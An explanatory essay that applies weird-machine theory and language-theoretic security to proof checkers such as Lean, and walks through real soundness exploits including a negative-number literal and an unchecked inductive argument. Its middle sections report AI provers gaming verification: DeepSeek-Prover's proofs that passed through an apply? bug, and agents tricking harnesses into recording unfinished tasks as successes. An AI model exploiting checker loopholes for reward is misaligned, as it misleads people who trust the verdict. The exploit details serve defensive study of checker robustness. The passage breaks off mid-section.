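# Proof checkers as parsers of hostile input: weird machines and language-theoretic security

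## Why a proof checker faces hostile input

A proof assistant is a program for writing mathematical proofs in a formal language and checking every step against the rules of logic. Mathematicians use them to settle whether long arguments are correct, and engineers use them to prove that programs do what they should. The best known are Lean, Rocq (called Coq until 2025), Isabelle and the HOL family. Hales (2026) lists the four-colour theorem, the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing and Fermat's Last Theorem among the results that now have machine-checked proofs, in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*.

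Until recently, the people who wrote machine-checked proofs wanted them to be right, and they wrote slowly. The Kepler proof took about 20 work-years and ran to about 500,000 lines. The AI-written proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic announced in September 2026 ran to 13 million lines of Lean, generated in 11 days. A month later OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, around 45% of them with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians. No referee will read all of that, so confidence in the theorems rests on a program that reads a file and accepts or rejects it. Like a PDF viewer or a web browser, that program receives files from strangers, some of whom may want it to go wrong.

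### From source text to verdict

Here is a small theorem in Lean. It states that if *p* and *q* both hold, then so do *q* and *p*.

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
  constructor
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

The first line gives the name, the hypothesis *h* and, after the last colon, the conclusion. The remaining lines are instructions, which Lean users call tactics: split the goal in two, close the first half with the right part of *h* and the second with the left part. The elaborator, the large part of Lean that turns what users write into formal logic, runs these instructions and produces a proof term, a complete formal proof stored as a data structure. With nothing left implicit, the term is:

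```
fun (p q : Prop) (h : And p q) =>
  And.intro q p (And.right p q h) (And.left p q h)
```

Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof of the statement as a value of that type, so it checks proofs by checking types, much as a compiler does. The kernel, the small trusted part of a proof assistant that accepts or rejects proofs, does this checking. For `swap`, which turns a proof of `And p q` into a proof of `And q p`, the kernel works from the inside out. The hypothesis `h` has type `And p q`. `And.right` takes a proof of a conjunction and returns a proof of its second half, so `And.right p q h` has type `q`. Similarly, `And.left p q h` has type `p`. These are the two arguments `And.intro q p` requires, a proof of `q` followed by a proof of `p`. The kernel compares the resulting type with the one the user declared. They match, so it adds `swap` to its environment, the table of declarations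 that later proofs may cite. If the elaborator had put the two arguments in the wrong order, the kernel would have found a proof of `p` where it needed one of `q`, and rejected the proof.

The types in this example match letter for letter, but often the kernel has to compute to determine whether two types match. For example, 2 + 2 = 4 has a proof that uses only the principle that everything equals itself, and the kernel accepts it because 2 + 2 evaluates to 4. The kernel treats two terms as the same if computation shows that they are, a relation type theorists call definitional equality. A kernel for Lean or Rocq is therefore an evaluator for a small programming language as well as a proof checker.

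This division of labour exists so that nobody has to trust the elaborator, which is large and which users constantly extend with metaprograms, their own code that runs inside the proof assistant. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who want to write kernels, cites Adam Chlipala's account of this principle, the de Bruijn criterion, which says that bugs in even an elaborate proof search do no harm if a small program checks the result. Lean's kernel is only relatively small, because it also checks the definitions of inductive types (data types defined by their constructors) and has built-in shortcuts for large numbers and text strings.

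The kernel is also one program by one team. Lean users can therefore write every declaration and proof term in a development to a text file, called the export file, and give it to an external checker, a separate program that rechecks everything. The checker parses the file into names, expressions and declarations, then takes the declarations one at a time. It checks that the name is new, that the stated type is a type and that every variable in that type has a binder. For a theorem, it then infers the type of the proof term and compares it with the statement. At the end it prints the statements so that users can check that these are the theorems they meant. The guide also recommends exporting because anyone who relies on an unexported proof also trusts the elaborator, the parser and the rest of Lean outside the kernel. De Moura (2026) announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that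 Lean now comes with four additional kernels and one command that runs them all.

If the kernel accepts one proof of False, it will accept a proof of any statement, because every statement follows from False in a single step. A fault that lets a checker accept a proof of a false statement is called a soundness bug.

### Two kinds of kernel

Lean and Rocq store the proof as an object and inspect it. HOL and Isabelle descend from LCF, a design that Robin Milner and colleagues developed in the 1970s, which need not store proofs. An LCF kernel is a module in a programming language, originally ML, that defines a type of theorems. Code outside the module cannot build theorems directly, but it can call the module's functions, one for each inference rule. The function for modus ponens, for example, takes the theorems "A implies B" and "A" and returns the theorem "B". A program of any size may call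 these functions in any order, and the language's type system ensures that every theorem it produces comes from the rules. To prove `swap`, a program would assume the conjunction, call the rules that extract each half, call the rule that joins them in the opposite order, and discharge the assumption. The kernel carries out each step when it is called and can then discard its record of the step.

Hostile input to a proof-term kernel is data that the kernel has to read, evaluate and check, whereas hostile input to an LCF kernel is a program running in the same process. An LCF kernel is therefore only as well protected as its language's modules are from each other. OCaml, the language of the LCF-style system HOL Light, has a function called `Obj.magic` that lets code pass off any value as a theorem. Lean in everyday use has both problems, since metaprograms share a process with its kernel and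 can pass it declarations directly. But Lean users can separate a proof from the program that made it by exporting the proof to a file, so that the checker only has to handle the file.

### What the attacker controls

The threat model in the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* separates honest proofs from malicious ones. An honest author may make mistakes or write buggy tactics, while a malicious one tries to mislead the user, exploit bugs or compromise the system. The manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category.

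The Lean manual recommends stricter checks for more serious threats. Against honest mistakes, it is mostly enough to look for a tick mark in the editor and run a command that lists the axioms behind a theorem. That command exposes `sorry`, the placeholder Lean users put in for a gap they mean to fill later. Both checks are of little use against a metaprogram that writes an unchecked theorem straight into the environment. The tool lean4checker addresses this threat by replaying the stored declarations through the kernel. However, it reads them from .olean files, Lean's compiled binary files, without validating the format, and an attacker can craft a malformed file. The strictest tool, comparator, builds the submission in a sandbox and exports the proof terms. Outside the sandbox, it validates the export, replays it through the kernel, and checks that the theorem is the one the user wrote down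 beforehand in a trusted file. The manual considers comparator necessary only in high-risk settings, such as proof marketplaces and competitions with large rewards.

Some researchers already treat a proof checker's input as potentially hostile. *OEIS Open* (2026), a benchmark that tests language models on conjectures about integer sequences, gives its agents shell access, so they could in principle tamper with the mathematical library, the Lean installation or the file that states the problem. The benchmark therefore lets only the Lean source text leave the agent's container and replays every submitted declaration through a fresh kernel. This still requires trusting the kernel, the checking tool around it and the isolation of the containers.

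A submission can also deceive people when the kernel works correctly. *Type Checking in Lean 4* mentions redefining a notion deep in the dependencies, where no referee will look, or using look-alike Unicode characters to disguise a changed definition. Wrong statements also occur without malice. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five widely used Lean benchmarks and found 398 issues that a machine could certify, such as theorems with counterexamples or with hypotheses that nothing satisfies. In all these cases people misread a correct verdict, whereas hostile input in the security sense makes the verdict itself wrong.

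### Who would submit a hostile proof

The plainest motive for attacking a proof checker is to collect a bounty. Another is to compromise the projects that rely on it. A security advisory from Openwall (2026) describes how a package that other projects depend on can carry a malicious metaprogram, and whatever they build on it may inherit unsound results. A third motive is publicity. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) recounts how, in July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that got past Lean's kernel through a soundness bug. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this a cheeky part of the rollout of Kumar's company, which uses a verified checker.

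The submitter that worries people most is a language model in training, which has no motive in the ordinary sense. In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write Lean proofs by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for each proof that Lean verified and 0 otherwise. Each round sent 8,192 candidate proofs to the checker, 32 for each of 256 problems. In *A more robust RL pipeline?*, a thread on the Lean community's chat server, GasStationManager (2025) pointed out that if the checker has a flaw, a model that explores enough will hit it, training will reinforce whatever hit it, and nothing will notify the developers. One remedy proposed in the thread is to plant canaries, statements known to be false, among the training problems, so that any "proof" of one exposes the checker's flaw. Its proposer noted that discarding the models that "prove" canaries might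 leave the ones that have learned to avoid them.

### Do AI provers do this unasked?

Lean's developers disagree about whether an AI model will look for bugs in Lean when its task is to prove a theorem. De Moura, who created Lean, wrote in March 2026 that AI systems trained on it sometimes try to cheat through bugs in the implementation. After the Collatz file he commented, as quoted by Openwall, that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels" and that it would keep happening. Breitner, who also works on Lean, calls the worry theoretical in *Riemann con leche* (2026). By December 2026 he had not seen an agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to, only publicity stunts that made an agent look sneaky. De Moura's later remark is about ability, and Breitner agrees that the models have become very good at finding bugs.

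One well-documented case involves DeepSeek's prover. Its paper reported, under the heading of skill discovery, that the smaller of its two models had solved 13 university competition problems that the larger one could not, often by an odd route that used functions on cardinal numbers. Within a day of the release, participants in Jiang's thread *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (2025) noticed that both sample proofs in the appendix used `apply?`, a tactic that searches the library for suggestions and is not supposed to appear in a finished proof. Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, worked out how such proofs were accepted.

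When `apply?` finds nothing that closes the goal, it fills the gap with a placeholder. In the version of Lean that DeepSeek used, it did this without logging an error. The detour through cardinals then triggered a second error, about type universes (the levels into which Lean sorts its types). Lean suppresses error messages that contain this kind of placeholder, because whatever created the placeholder should already have reported the original fault, so no message appeared. The second error also stopped elaboration, so the theorem never reached the kernel or the environment. The build succeeded, and lean4checker reported no errors, probably because there was no theorem for it to recheck.

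Ammanamanchi and colleagues count at least three claimed proofs that relied on this bug. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) flags another from the same small model. In that proof, `apply?` is the last fallback and runs only after the ordinary tactics have failed.

Kim Morrison, one of Lean's developers, classed the fault as a user interface bug, not a soundness bug, because nobody could have used the missing theorem to prove anything else. Morrison also argued that anyone running an AI pipeline should check that the theorem exists at the end. It is less clear whether the model exploited the bug deliberately. Zhu attributed the discovery to random generation on a very large scale. Jason Rute, who works on machine learning for theorem proving, thought the model might have mistaken the step for a legitimate one. The 13 extra solutions came from a mode in which the model writes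 code with no intermediate reasoning, so they have no reasoning to examine. *LeanTree* (2025) tentatively suggests that reinforcement learning taught the trick to the small model and not to the large one. Ammanamanchi and colleagues go much further and write that provers trained this way "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward". A handful of proofs can't support a claim about *any* loophole, but they make it likely that a prover trained on a checker's verdict can settle on a bug that nobody pointed out to it.

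Other reports are more about the tools around Lean than about Lean itself. *Growing an Agent/Prover Interface* (2026), which tested agents in both Rocq and Lean, found that they sometimes try to trick the test harness into recording an unfinished task as a success. In *Vero* (2026), a benchmark for verified software, the most common shortcut was `native_decide`, a tactic that settles a question by running compiled code and adds an axiom in place of a kernel-checked proof. In one case, 28 of 53 specifications failed for that reason. Using `native_decide` is more a shortcut than an exploit, because it is a documented feature and shows up in the list of axioms.

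None of these cases is an unprompted attack on a kernel, so Breitner's observation still holds on that narrower question. It may not hold in future, and it may already be wrong. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* points out that OpenAI has reported soundness bugs to Lean's developers, and that it is unclear whether deliberate searches found all of them or whether some surfaced while a model was gaming its reward. The post's two authors have bet $256 on whether, within a year, a flawed AI-generated Lean proof of some notable result will pass comparator and hold up for at least 48 hours under expert attention. Max, who has a background in security, expects that one will. Thomas, who writes Lean metaprograms for a living, bets against it. He also expects models to cheat, but thinks the Lean community has good enough tools to catch them in time.

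For the design of a checker, motive matters less than all this might suggest. A tool that sends random packets to a network server has no intentions either, but it can still crash the server. Security engineers decide how to parse a packet without asking whether its sender meant harm. The theory of weird machines explains how crafted input takes over the program that reads it, and language-theoretic security is a set of design rules meant to prevent this. Both were developed for network packets and file formats. A proof is also a file from a stranger, but it is written in a far richer language, and a checker has to compute to decide whether it is valid. Do the same defences work for proofs?

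## What a weird machine is

The term comes from people who write exploits. According to Dartmouth's *What are Weird Machines?*, Sergey Bratus, a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, first used it in a 2009 talk to describe how attackers find an unplanned computer inside a program and then program it with crafted input. Researchers have since published at least three definitions, which differ on what makes a computation weird. The difference matters for proof checkers because a kernel routinely computes on strangers' input, and a definition that treated all such computation as an attack would be useless.

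### Input as a program

The informal definition grew out of the buffer overflow. A C program sets aside, say, 64 bytes for some input and copies the input there without checking its length. The return address, where the processor continues when the current function ends, is a little further along in memory. Input that is long enough overwrites this address, so an attacker can choose where the function returns. In the early attacks, it returned to machine code that the attacker had put in the input.

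Bratus, Locasto and colleagues point out in *Exploit Programming* (2011) that even here the program's own code carried out the crucial steps, since its copying loop did the overwriting and its return instruction made the jump. Attackers soon used existing code for the rest as well. In 1997 one of them jumped to code already present in the standard C library, and by 2000 others were chaining several pieces of existing code, each of which ended by passing control to the next. The input then contained no machine code, only data laid out in the order in which those pieces would use it.

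At that point exploitation looks like programming. The borrowed pieces are the instructions, the crafted input is the program, and the target, including its bugs, is the computer. Bratus and colleagues call the pieces "weird instructions", and some are indirect. For example, one old memory allocator kept its free blocks in a linked list, with the pointers stored next to users' data. If an overflow overwrites those pointers, the allocator's routine bookkeeping becomes an instruction that writes four bytes to an address, both chosen by the attacker.

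A weird machine is the part of a target that crafted input can program to do things its designers thought impossible. Building an exploit means finding the places where input affects the target's internal state, reducing their effects to a few reliable operations, and combining those operations into a program. The exploit is a constructive proof that the weird machine exists, which anyone can check by running it.

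This rests on a general view of input, which Bratus, Darley and colleagues (2014) state in *Beyond Planted Bugs in "Trusting Trust"* as "every input is in fact a program for its target". When a computer matches a string against a regular expression, the characters move a small automaton from state to state, and a programmer can list every state it could reach. Nobody can do this for an ad hoc parser that reads a complicated format.

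This works very well as a way to look for problems, but as a definition it depends on what the designers expected, which they seldom write down.

### Proofs from strangers

Julien Vanegue's definition comes from proof-carrying code, a setting much closer to proof checkers. There, a host computer receives a program from a stranger together with a proof that the program is safe, and runs the program only if the proof checks. In *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), Necula was thinking of uses such as network filters that run fast inside an operating system's memory, where a stray write could do great damage.

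The host first publishes a safety policy that lists the permitted operations and the conditions for performing them. It then computes a logical formula, the verification condition, from the stranger's program. If the formula is true, the program obeys the policy. For an instruction that loads a word from memory, for example, the formula requires that the program may read that address and that the next instruction's requirements hold after the load. The stranger has to find a proof of the whole formula. The host only has to check it once, and can then run the program as often as it likes without further safety checks. The host needs no signature and does not have to know who wrote the program. Necula observes that if someone tampers with the program or the proof, either the check fails or the altered program is also safe.

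Vanegue (2014), in *The Weird Machines in Proof-Carrying Code*, is less comfortable with those altered programs. A proof of this kind constrains certain values at certain points in a program but does not account for everything the program does in between. If a program satisfies a safety proof with given invariants and a given final condition, a different program will usually satisfy the same proof, and that program may do extra work chosen by the attacker. Vanegue calls this proof aliasing. The weird machine consists of the untrusted instructions and control flow that can occur because the proof system does not capture every requirement for a safe program.

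To make this more exact, Vanegue starts from the program's control-flow graph, whose nodes are blocks of instructions. He adds a node for each way of executing only some of a block's instructions in order, as happens when an exception cuts a block short. A state is weird if such a partial run reaches it and the state does not satisfy the condition proved for the full block. He admits that a complete definition is still missing. It would have to model both the stack and attacks that use one run to learn something and a second to exploit it.

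Vanegue and Necula disagree less than they seem to because they ask different questions. Necula asks whether a program is safe under the policy, while Vanegue asks whether it does only what its specification describes. He says that answering this second question was never the original goal of proof-carrying code. In mathematics, aliasing by itself is harmless, since a theorem may have many proofs, some with unnecessary steps, and a checker should accept them all.

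His catalogue of attacks transfers better. He sorts them by the part of the system that leaves something out.

An attack on the policy exploits rules that permit too much. If the policy lets code and data mix, perhaps to allow self-modifying programs, an attacker can write data, run it as code, and have that code write more data. An attack on the memory model exploits a gap in how the proofs describe storage. Vanegue's example is the model used by CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked correctness proof. The model works in bytes and has no bit fields of arbitrary length, so it does not describe conversions between a 31-bit field and a 32-bit integer.

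The machine abstraction is the simplified processor that the proofs are about, and an attacker can use whatever it omits. Necula's worked example leaves out what happens when an addition overflows. Another possible omission is that real memory sometimes changes by itself, which Govindavajhala and Appel (2003) exploited in *Using Memory Errors to Attack a Virtual Machine*. They wrote a Java program that passes Java's type checker, fills memory with pointers to a single object, and waits for a cosmic ray or a heat lamp to flip a bit. The flipped pointer usually leads to an object of a different type, which lets the program build a procedure that writes any value to any address. About 70% of single-bit errors in the program's data were enough for a takeover. The attack worked even though the type check was correct, because the check assumed that memory returns the word last written to it. Govindavajhala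 and Appel note that the technique also threatens proof-carrying code.

The formal system is the logic itself. Vanegue worries that ordinary logics do not count how often a proof uses a hypothesis, which leaves room for extra operations that do not invalidate the proof. He suggests linear logic, which does count. More simply, a rule can be wrong. Wu, Appel and Stump (2003) report in *Foundational Proof Checkers with Small Witnesses* that other researchers had shown one typing rule of SpecialJ, a proof-carrying code system for Java, to be unsound. A host running Necula's checker had to trust about 26,000 lines of code and axioms, an error in any of which might let an unsafe program through. Wu and colleagues describe an alternative with under 2,700 trusted lines, in which the typing rules must be proved instead of assumed as axioms. This last class is the most worrying for a proof assistant,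 because the logic is all it offers.

### States that should not exist

We can only say that a program has gone wrong if we know what it was supposed to do. Dullien's *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (2017) therefore begins with the intended machine, the abstract machine that the programmer meant to build. It has a set of states, a starting state, a rule δ that maps a state and an input to the next state, and another rule that gives the output. Real computers have finite memory, so a finite-state machine is enough, though the number of states may be extremely large.

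Dullien's example is a small server that stores secrets. A user sends a password and a secret, both nonzero 32-bit numbers, and the server stores the pair unless it already holds 5,000 pairs. If someone later sends the same password, the server prints the secret and deletes the pair. A state of the intended machine is a set of stored pairs.

No such machine exists in hardware, so the programmer writes a program that makes a general-purpose processor emulate it. The processor has its own states, each consisting of everything in memory plus the current position in the program. A map γ takes each intended state to all the processor states that can represent it, and a second map α goes back, from a processor state to the intended state it represents, if there is one. Dullien sorts the processor's states with these maps:

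- A state is sane if α is defined on it, so that it represents some state of the intended machine.
- A state is transitory if it occurs partway through an intended step and is certain to end in the right sane state, whatever input arrives and before the program outputs anything. The server passes through one when it has written the password to memory but not yet the secret.
- Every other state is weird.

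A program can enter a weird state through a programmer's mistake, a hardware fault or a damaged copy of its code. This is dangerous because the program usually keeps running. It applies the same steps as before, although they make sense only on sane states, and each new input selects the next step. Dullien defines the weird machine as the resulting computing device. It starts in the first weird state and stops if the program returns to a sane or transitory one. The attacker's inputs are its instructions. Nobody designed this instruction set, and the attacker has to work out by experiment what each instruction does.

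Exploitation has three stages: manoeuvring the program into a suitable sane state, pushing it from there into a weird state, and programming the weird machine until it violates a security property. The property is part of the specification and has to be defined beforehand. For the server, the property is that an attacker who sends *n* messages obtains someone else's secret with probability at most *n*/2³², which is no better than guessing passwords.

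Dullien wrote two versions of this server and let the attacker stop the program at any moment and flip one bit of memory outside the registers. One version stores its pairs in a linked list. Each entry fills three neighbouring memory cells with a password, a secret and a pointer to the next entry. The attacker stores and retrieves a few pairs until one of their entries sits directly before the victim's in memory, then flips a bit that adds 1 to the pointer to that entry. The server now starts reading the entry one cell too late, so it treats the attacker's secret as the password, the pointer as the secret, and the victim's password as the pointer. When the attacker retrieves this misread entry, the server's normal deletion code overwrites the victim's password with a predictable number, in this case 12. The attacker then sends 12 as the password and receives the victim's secret.

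The other version keeps its pairs in a flat array with no pointers. A flipped bit can still put it into a weird state, for instance one in which two entries have the same password, but this barely helps an attacker. Dullien proves that an attacker without the bit flip could get the same output with at most 10,000 extra messages, which is very few compared with the four billion possible passwords. A program can therefore reach a weird state without being exploitable, and the choice of data structure can determine whether it is exploitable.

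The server executes no instructions out of order in either version, so the example separates Vanegue's definition from Dullien's. Vanegue defines weirdness by which instructions run, whereas Dullien defines it by the states they run on. Bratus and colleagues cover both cases but do not specify what counts as unexpected.

### A checker that accepts circular proofs

All this applies to proof checkers without any memory corruption. Consider a checker for proofs in propositional logic. Each line of a proof contains a formula and a justification, which is either an axiom or modus ponens from two other lines. The axioms include all formulas of the forms A → A, A → (B → A) and False → A. The checker works like this:

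```
load all lines of the file into a table L
for k = 1, 2, ..., n:
    if line k cites an axiom:
        require that L[k] is an instance of that axiom
    if line k cites modus ponens from lines i and j:
        require that L[i] is the formula  L[j] → L[k]
accept the file and print every formula in L as a theorem
```

It looks reasonable, and it accepts this file:

```
1.  False             modus ponens from lines 2 and 1
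2.  False → False     axiom
```

To check line 1, the checker looks up line 2 and finds False → False, then looks up line 1 itself and finds False. The implication has the required form, so line 1 passes. Line 2 also passes because it is an instance of A → A. The checker accepts the same two-line proof with any formula in place of False, including the Collatz conjecture and its negation.

The intended machine's state is the list of formulas proved so far, which starts empty. At each step, the machine reads the next line of the file. If the formula on that line is an axiom, or follows by modus ponens from two formulas already on the list, the machine adds it to the list. Otherwise it rejects the file. Every formula on the list is therefore derivable, by induction on the list's length.

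The real checker emulates this list with the table and the counter *k*. After it passes line *k*, the first *k* entries of the table stand for the formulas proved so far, and the entries below are input it has not yet checked. The missing check is that *i* < *k* and *j* < *k*. (The inequalities must be strict, because with *i* ≤ *k* and *j* ≤ *k* an attacker could swap the two lines and still let the line for φ cite itself.) *The Good, the Bad, and the Weird*, an essay by the security company Trail of Bits, calls this kind of gap a loose contract, meaning that the code runs under more conditions than its author intended. Here, the programmer expected modus ponens to use earlier lines, but the code accepts any lines.

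The program enters the weird state as soon as it passes line 1. Its table and counter now represent a list of proved formulas that consists of False, and the intended machine has no such state. The security property is soundness, meaning that the checker prints a formula only if the formula is derivable. We can state this as a game like Dullien's, in which the attacker may submit any file and wins if the checker prints an underivable formula. The attacker's chance of winning against the intended machine is exactly zero, because there is no password to guess.

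Two more lines show how the weird machine runs:

```
3.  False → ψ         axiom
4.  ψ                 modus ponens from lines 3 and 1
```

Both steps are correct and cite only what they should. The checker applies its ordinary rules to a state that should not exist, and those rules let the attacker derive any ψ. The attacker does not need these steps in this toy example, since the circular trick yields ψ directly. If a bug yielded only some odd intermediate object, the attacker would need steps like these to derive False from it.

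This particular trick would not work on an LCF kernel, because a program cannot pass a theorem to the kernel's modus ponens function before creating that theorem.

The toy example also exposes a weakness in Dullien's definition. Suppose φ is p → p. The circular file then takes the checker from the empty list to a list containing p → p, but a valid file can reach the same list by citing the axiom. Both states are sane, and only the step between them is illegitimate. *Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation* (Paykin, Mertens and colleagues, 2019) criticises Dullien's definition for missing such cases. It defines an exploit by behaviour, as an attack that makes the compiled program do something the source program could not do in any context expressible in the source language. Its simplest example is a database query that should return one user's record but returns the whole table when the attacker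 enters "0 OR true" as the user number.

Paykin and colleagues also object that some weird states are harmless. The toy has such states too. The formula p → (q → q) has a three-line proof but is not an axiom, so no honest file can have it alone on the list. A circular proof of it puts the checker in a weird state, but the checker prints nothing underivable. The objection does not apply to Dullien's notion of exploitation, which requires a broken security property. His definition of a weird state leaves out unintended steps between sane states, but his proof about the flat array deals with them at some length.

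A circular proof of a derivable formula does no harm to a user who only wants to avoid believing falsehoods. But a user who has offered a bounty for a proof of a hard theorem would pay for two worthless lines, even if the theorem is derivable. That user needs the checker to accept a file only if it is a derivation, so the intended machine should record each line's justification along with its formula. Under that description, every circular file leads to a weird state, including the one for p → p. The definition therefore works only if the description of the intended machine captures the property the user needs.

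### Bugs, crashes and features

Suppose the toy checker mishandles brackets and rejects some valid proofs. It departs from its intended machine, but it ends in the ordinary rejecting state and prints nothing false, so the bug gives an attacker nothing to program. The `apply?` fault that DeepSeek's prover stumbled on is a mixed case, because the kernel's own state stayed valid while the build as a whole went wrong. Whether that counts as a weird state depends on whether the intended machine is only the kernel or everything up to the message the user reads.

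A crash ends the computation, so the attacker can no longer steer it. If a line of the toy proof cites line 900 of a two-line file, a program in a memory-safe language stops with an error. The same program in C might read past the end of the table, treat whatever is there as a formula, and continue. A bit flip can also have either result. In one series of trials, Govindavajhala and Appel's program detected 1,353 bit flips. It took over the virtual machine in 998 of them, and the virtual machine crashed in the rest. Dullien therefore prefers defences that detect a corrupted state and stop the program at once, which turns a would-be exploit into a crash. This works well for a proof checker, provided that the calling program treats a crash as a rejection. It works less well if the security property includes availability, as it might for a public proof-checking service. The definition by Paykin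 and colleagues is stricter than most users would want here, since it can count even a clean out-of-memory error as an exploit if the source language assumes unlimited memory.

Weird machines are hardest to distinguish from features that turn out to be Turing-complete, meaning they could carry out any computation given enough memory. Many writers call every such feature a weird machine. *Surprisingly Turing-Complete*, a running catalogue on the website gwern.net, uses the term for systems that support general computation by accident. *Weird Machines in Transport Layer Security* (2026), which looks for one in the protocol that encrypts web traffic, uses "a computation the designers did not intend" as its criterion. Bratus's own group has encouraged this usage with papers on the hidden computing power of well-formed program files.

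Dullien objected in a 2018 blog post, *Our misuse of "Turing completeness" and "weird machine" is harmful and confusing*. He points out that JavaScript and font renderers are Turing-complete, and that this doesn't determine whether an attacker can exploit them. Exploitation depends on which states an attacker can reach. In his sense, a weird machine appears only when the emulation of the intended machine breaks down, so using a system as designed doesn't create one, even if the results are surprising.

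For proof checkers his narrower usage is better. A stranger's proof may make a Lean or Rocq kernel spend hours checking definitional equality, but the kernel is still running as the intended machine. Under the broader usage every kernel would be a weird machine, and the term could no longer pick out a soundness bug. The broader usage is still useful as a warning about complexity. The steps of the intended machine become the instructions of the weird one, so Dullien expects a more complex intended machine to give an attacker more to work with, although how the programmer implemented the steps matters just as much. The toy checker has two kinds of step, while a kernel for a modern proof assistant can unfold definitions, reduce functions, do arithmetic on huge numbers and generate new rules from a stranger's inductive types. All of these would keep working after the kernel entered its first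 weird state.

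## Two Lean exploits read as weird machines

In January 2026 James Hanson used one bad number to put Lean's kernel into a weird state and "proved" Fermat's Last Theorem. In July a file from Ramana Kumar put the kernel into a weird state through an unchecked argument and "disproved" the Collatz conjecture. Both exploits used a metaprogram to pass the kernel a bad declaration, and Lean's list of axioms showed nothing wrong in either case. Writing the proof out as text and reading it back defeats the first exploit but not the second, because the faults are at different levels.

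### A negative natural number

Lean defines the natural numbers with two constructors, zero and successor, so the number 5 is by definition zero with successor applied five times. Arithmetic in that form would be too slow to be practical, so the kernel also accepts numerals, called literals, and computes with them using a library for large integers. Hanson (2026) attacked this shortcut in *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit*, a thread on the Lean community's chat server.

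The exploit uses a function called `unsafeCast` to relabel the integer −2³² as a natural number. The function performs no conversion, so the object in memory is still a negative integer. A metaprogram then builds a declaration of a natural number `badNat`, with this object as its literal value, and passes the declaration to the kernel. An ordinary definition would not have worked, because the kernel would have received only the name of the relabelled constant, not the object itself.

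The kernel accepts the declaration without further checks because a literal always has the type of natural numbers. The proof then uses `decide`, a tactic that settles a question by evaluating it, to compare `badNat` with 2⁶³ − 1. The kernel computes that `badNat` is neither at most that number nor greater than it. Every natural number must be one or the other, so this is a contradiction, and Fermat's Last Theorem follows from it. The only axiom listed for the theorem is the standard principle that equivalent propositions are equal.

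Hanson's choice of number suggests how the two answers arise. Lean keeps natural numbers up to 2⁶³ − 1 in a single machine word and stores larger ones as separate objects. Code that compares a one-word number with an object can therefore treat the object as larger without reading its value. That would explain the first answer, since `badNat` is an object. For the second, Lean treats "2⁶³ − 1 is less than `badNat`" as "2⁶³ is at most `badNat`". Since 2⁶³ is too large for one word, both sides are objects and the code compares their values. The result is false because 2⁶³ is greater than −2³².

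In Dullien's terms, the kernel enters a weird state when it stores `badNat`, because no state of the intended machine contains a negative natural number. The comparison code, which gives correct answers for every genuine natural number, then runs as written on `badNat`.

Two of the tools meant to catch cheating, lean4checker and SafeVerify, accepted the file. SafeVerify compares a submission with a reference file that states the theorem and leaves its proof as `sorry`. Both tools load .olean files, which are close to images of Lean's memory and so preserve the malformed number exactly. When the tools replayed the proof, the same kernel received the same number and computed the same two answers. Jason Rute asked whether this was then a valid proof, and Hanson replied that it was valid "in the same sense that missingno is a real pokemon". Missingno is a glitch creature that appears when a Pokémon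 game reads the wrong data as a monster.

Hanson thought the trick could in principle have collected bounties on a website called TheoremMarketplace. The site's operator replied that the bounties were in play money because he had not been confident that it was robust.

Comparator, which exports the proof as text before checking it, rejected the file. The exporter printed the number as 4294967296, without the minus sign. These digits were read back as the ordinary natural number 2³², which is at most 2⁶³ − 1, so the first of the two contradictory claims failed. Nobody had to anticipate the trick, because the text format cannot represent a natural number with a negative value.

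GasStationManager, who maintains SafeVerify, repaired it within six hours of Hanson's post. The tool was already meant to ban definitions marked unsafe, and Hanson's file contains one. But SafeVerify looked for them after replaying the file, and the replay skips unsafe definitions, so it found none. The repaired version looks before the replay. This catches Hanson's file by its unsafe definition but doesn't fix the underlying problem, because someone who edits an .olean file directly doesn't need one.

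Henrik Böving, who works on comparator, called the natural numbers a red herring because an attacker could craft an .olean file whose expressions point to the wrong places in memory. The only consistent defence he saw was not to load such files.

The participants disagreed about whose fault this was. GasStationManager argued that if the kernel handles natural numbers natively, it should do so robustly. Böving answered that everyday Lean is a fast path for well-meaning users, and that no kernel can guard every pointer it follows. Böving is right about the kernel, which was never designed to validate raw memory. But lean4checker and SafeVerify passed raw memory to it and then reported a false proof as good, which had the same effect as a soundness bug for anyone who relied on those tools.

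Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes another false proof of the theorem, from September, that belongs in a different category. It exploits a string-slicing function whose compiled code behaved differently from its logical definition. For a one-byte slice starting at an enormous offset, the definition gives the empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole original string. Together the two results make a contradiction. The proof needs `native_decide`, which adds an extra axiom that reveals the exploit. Hanson's exploit adds no such axiom, because the wrong answers come from the kernel's own arithmetic.

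### An argument that disappears

The July exploit needs no corrupted object. It goes through the code that handles inductive types.

When a user defines an inductive type, the kernel generates a recursor, a function that provides induction and recursion for the type, along with rules for computing with it. The recursor for the natural numbers takes a value for zero and a method for getting the value for *n* + 1 from *n* and the value for *n*, and returns a value for every number. In a proof, the value for *n* is the induction hypothesis. Every inductive type in an untrusted file therefore adds rules to the logic, and the kernel must reject definitions whose rules would lead to a contradiction.

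Nested types make this harder. Breitner (2024), in *nested inductives in the kernel*, gives the example of a tree whose only constructor takes a list of trees. Induction on such a tree has to reach the subtrees inside the list. The kernel therefore creates an auxiliary type, a special-purpose list of trees with its own constructors. It checks the tree and the special list together, as two types that refer to each other, then translates the result back to use the ordinary list.

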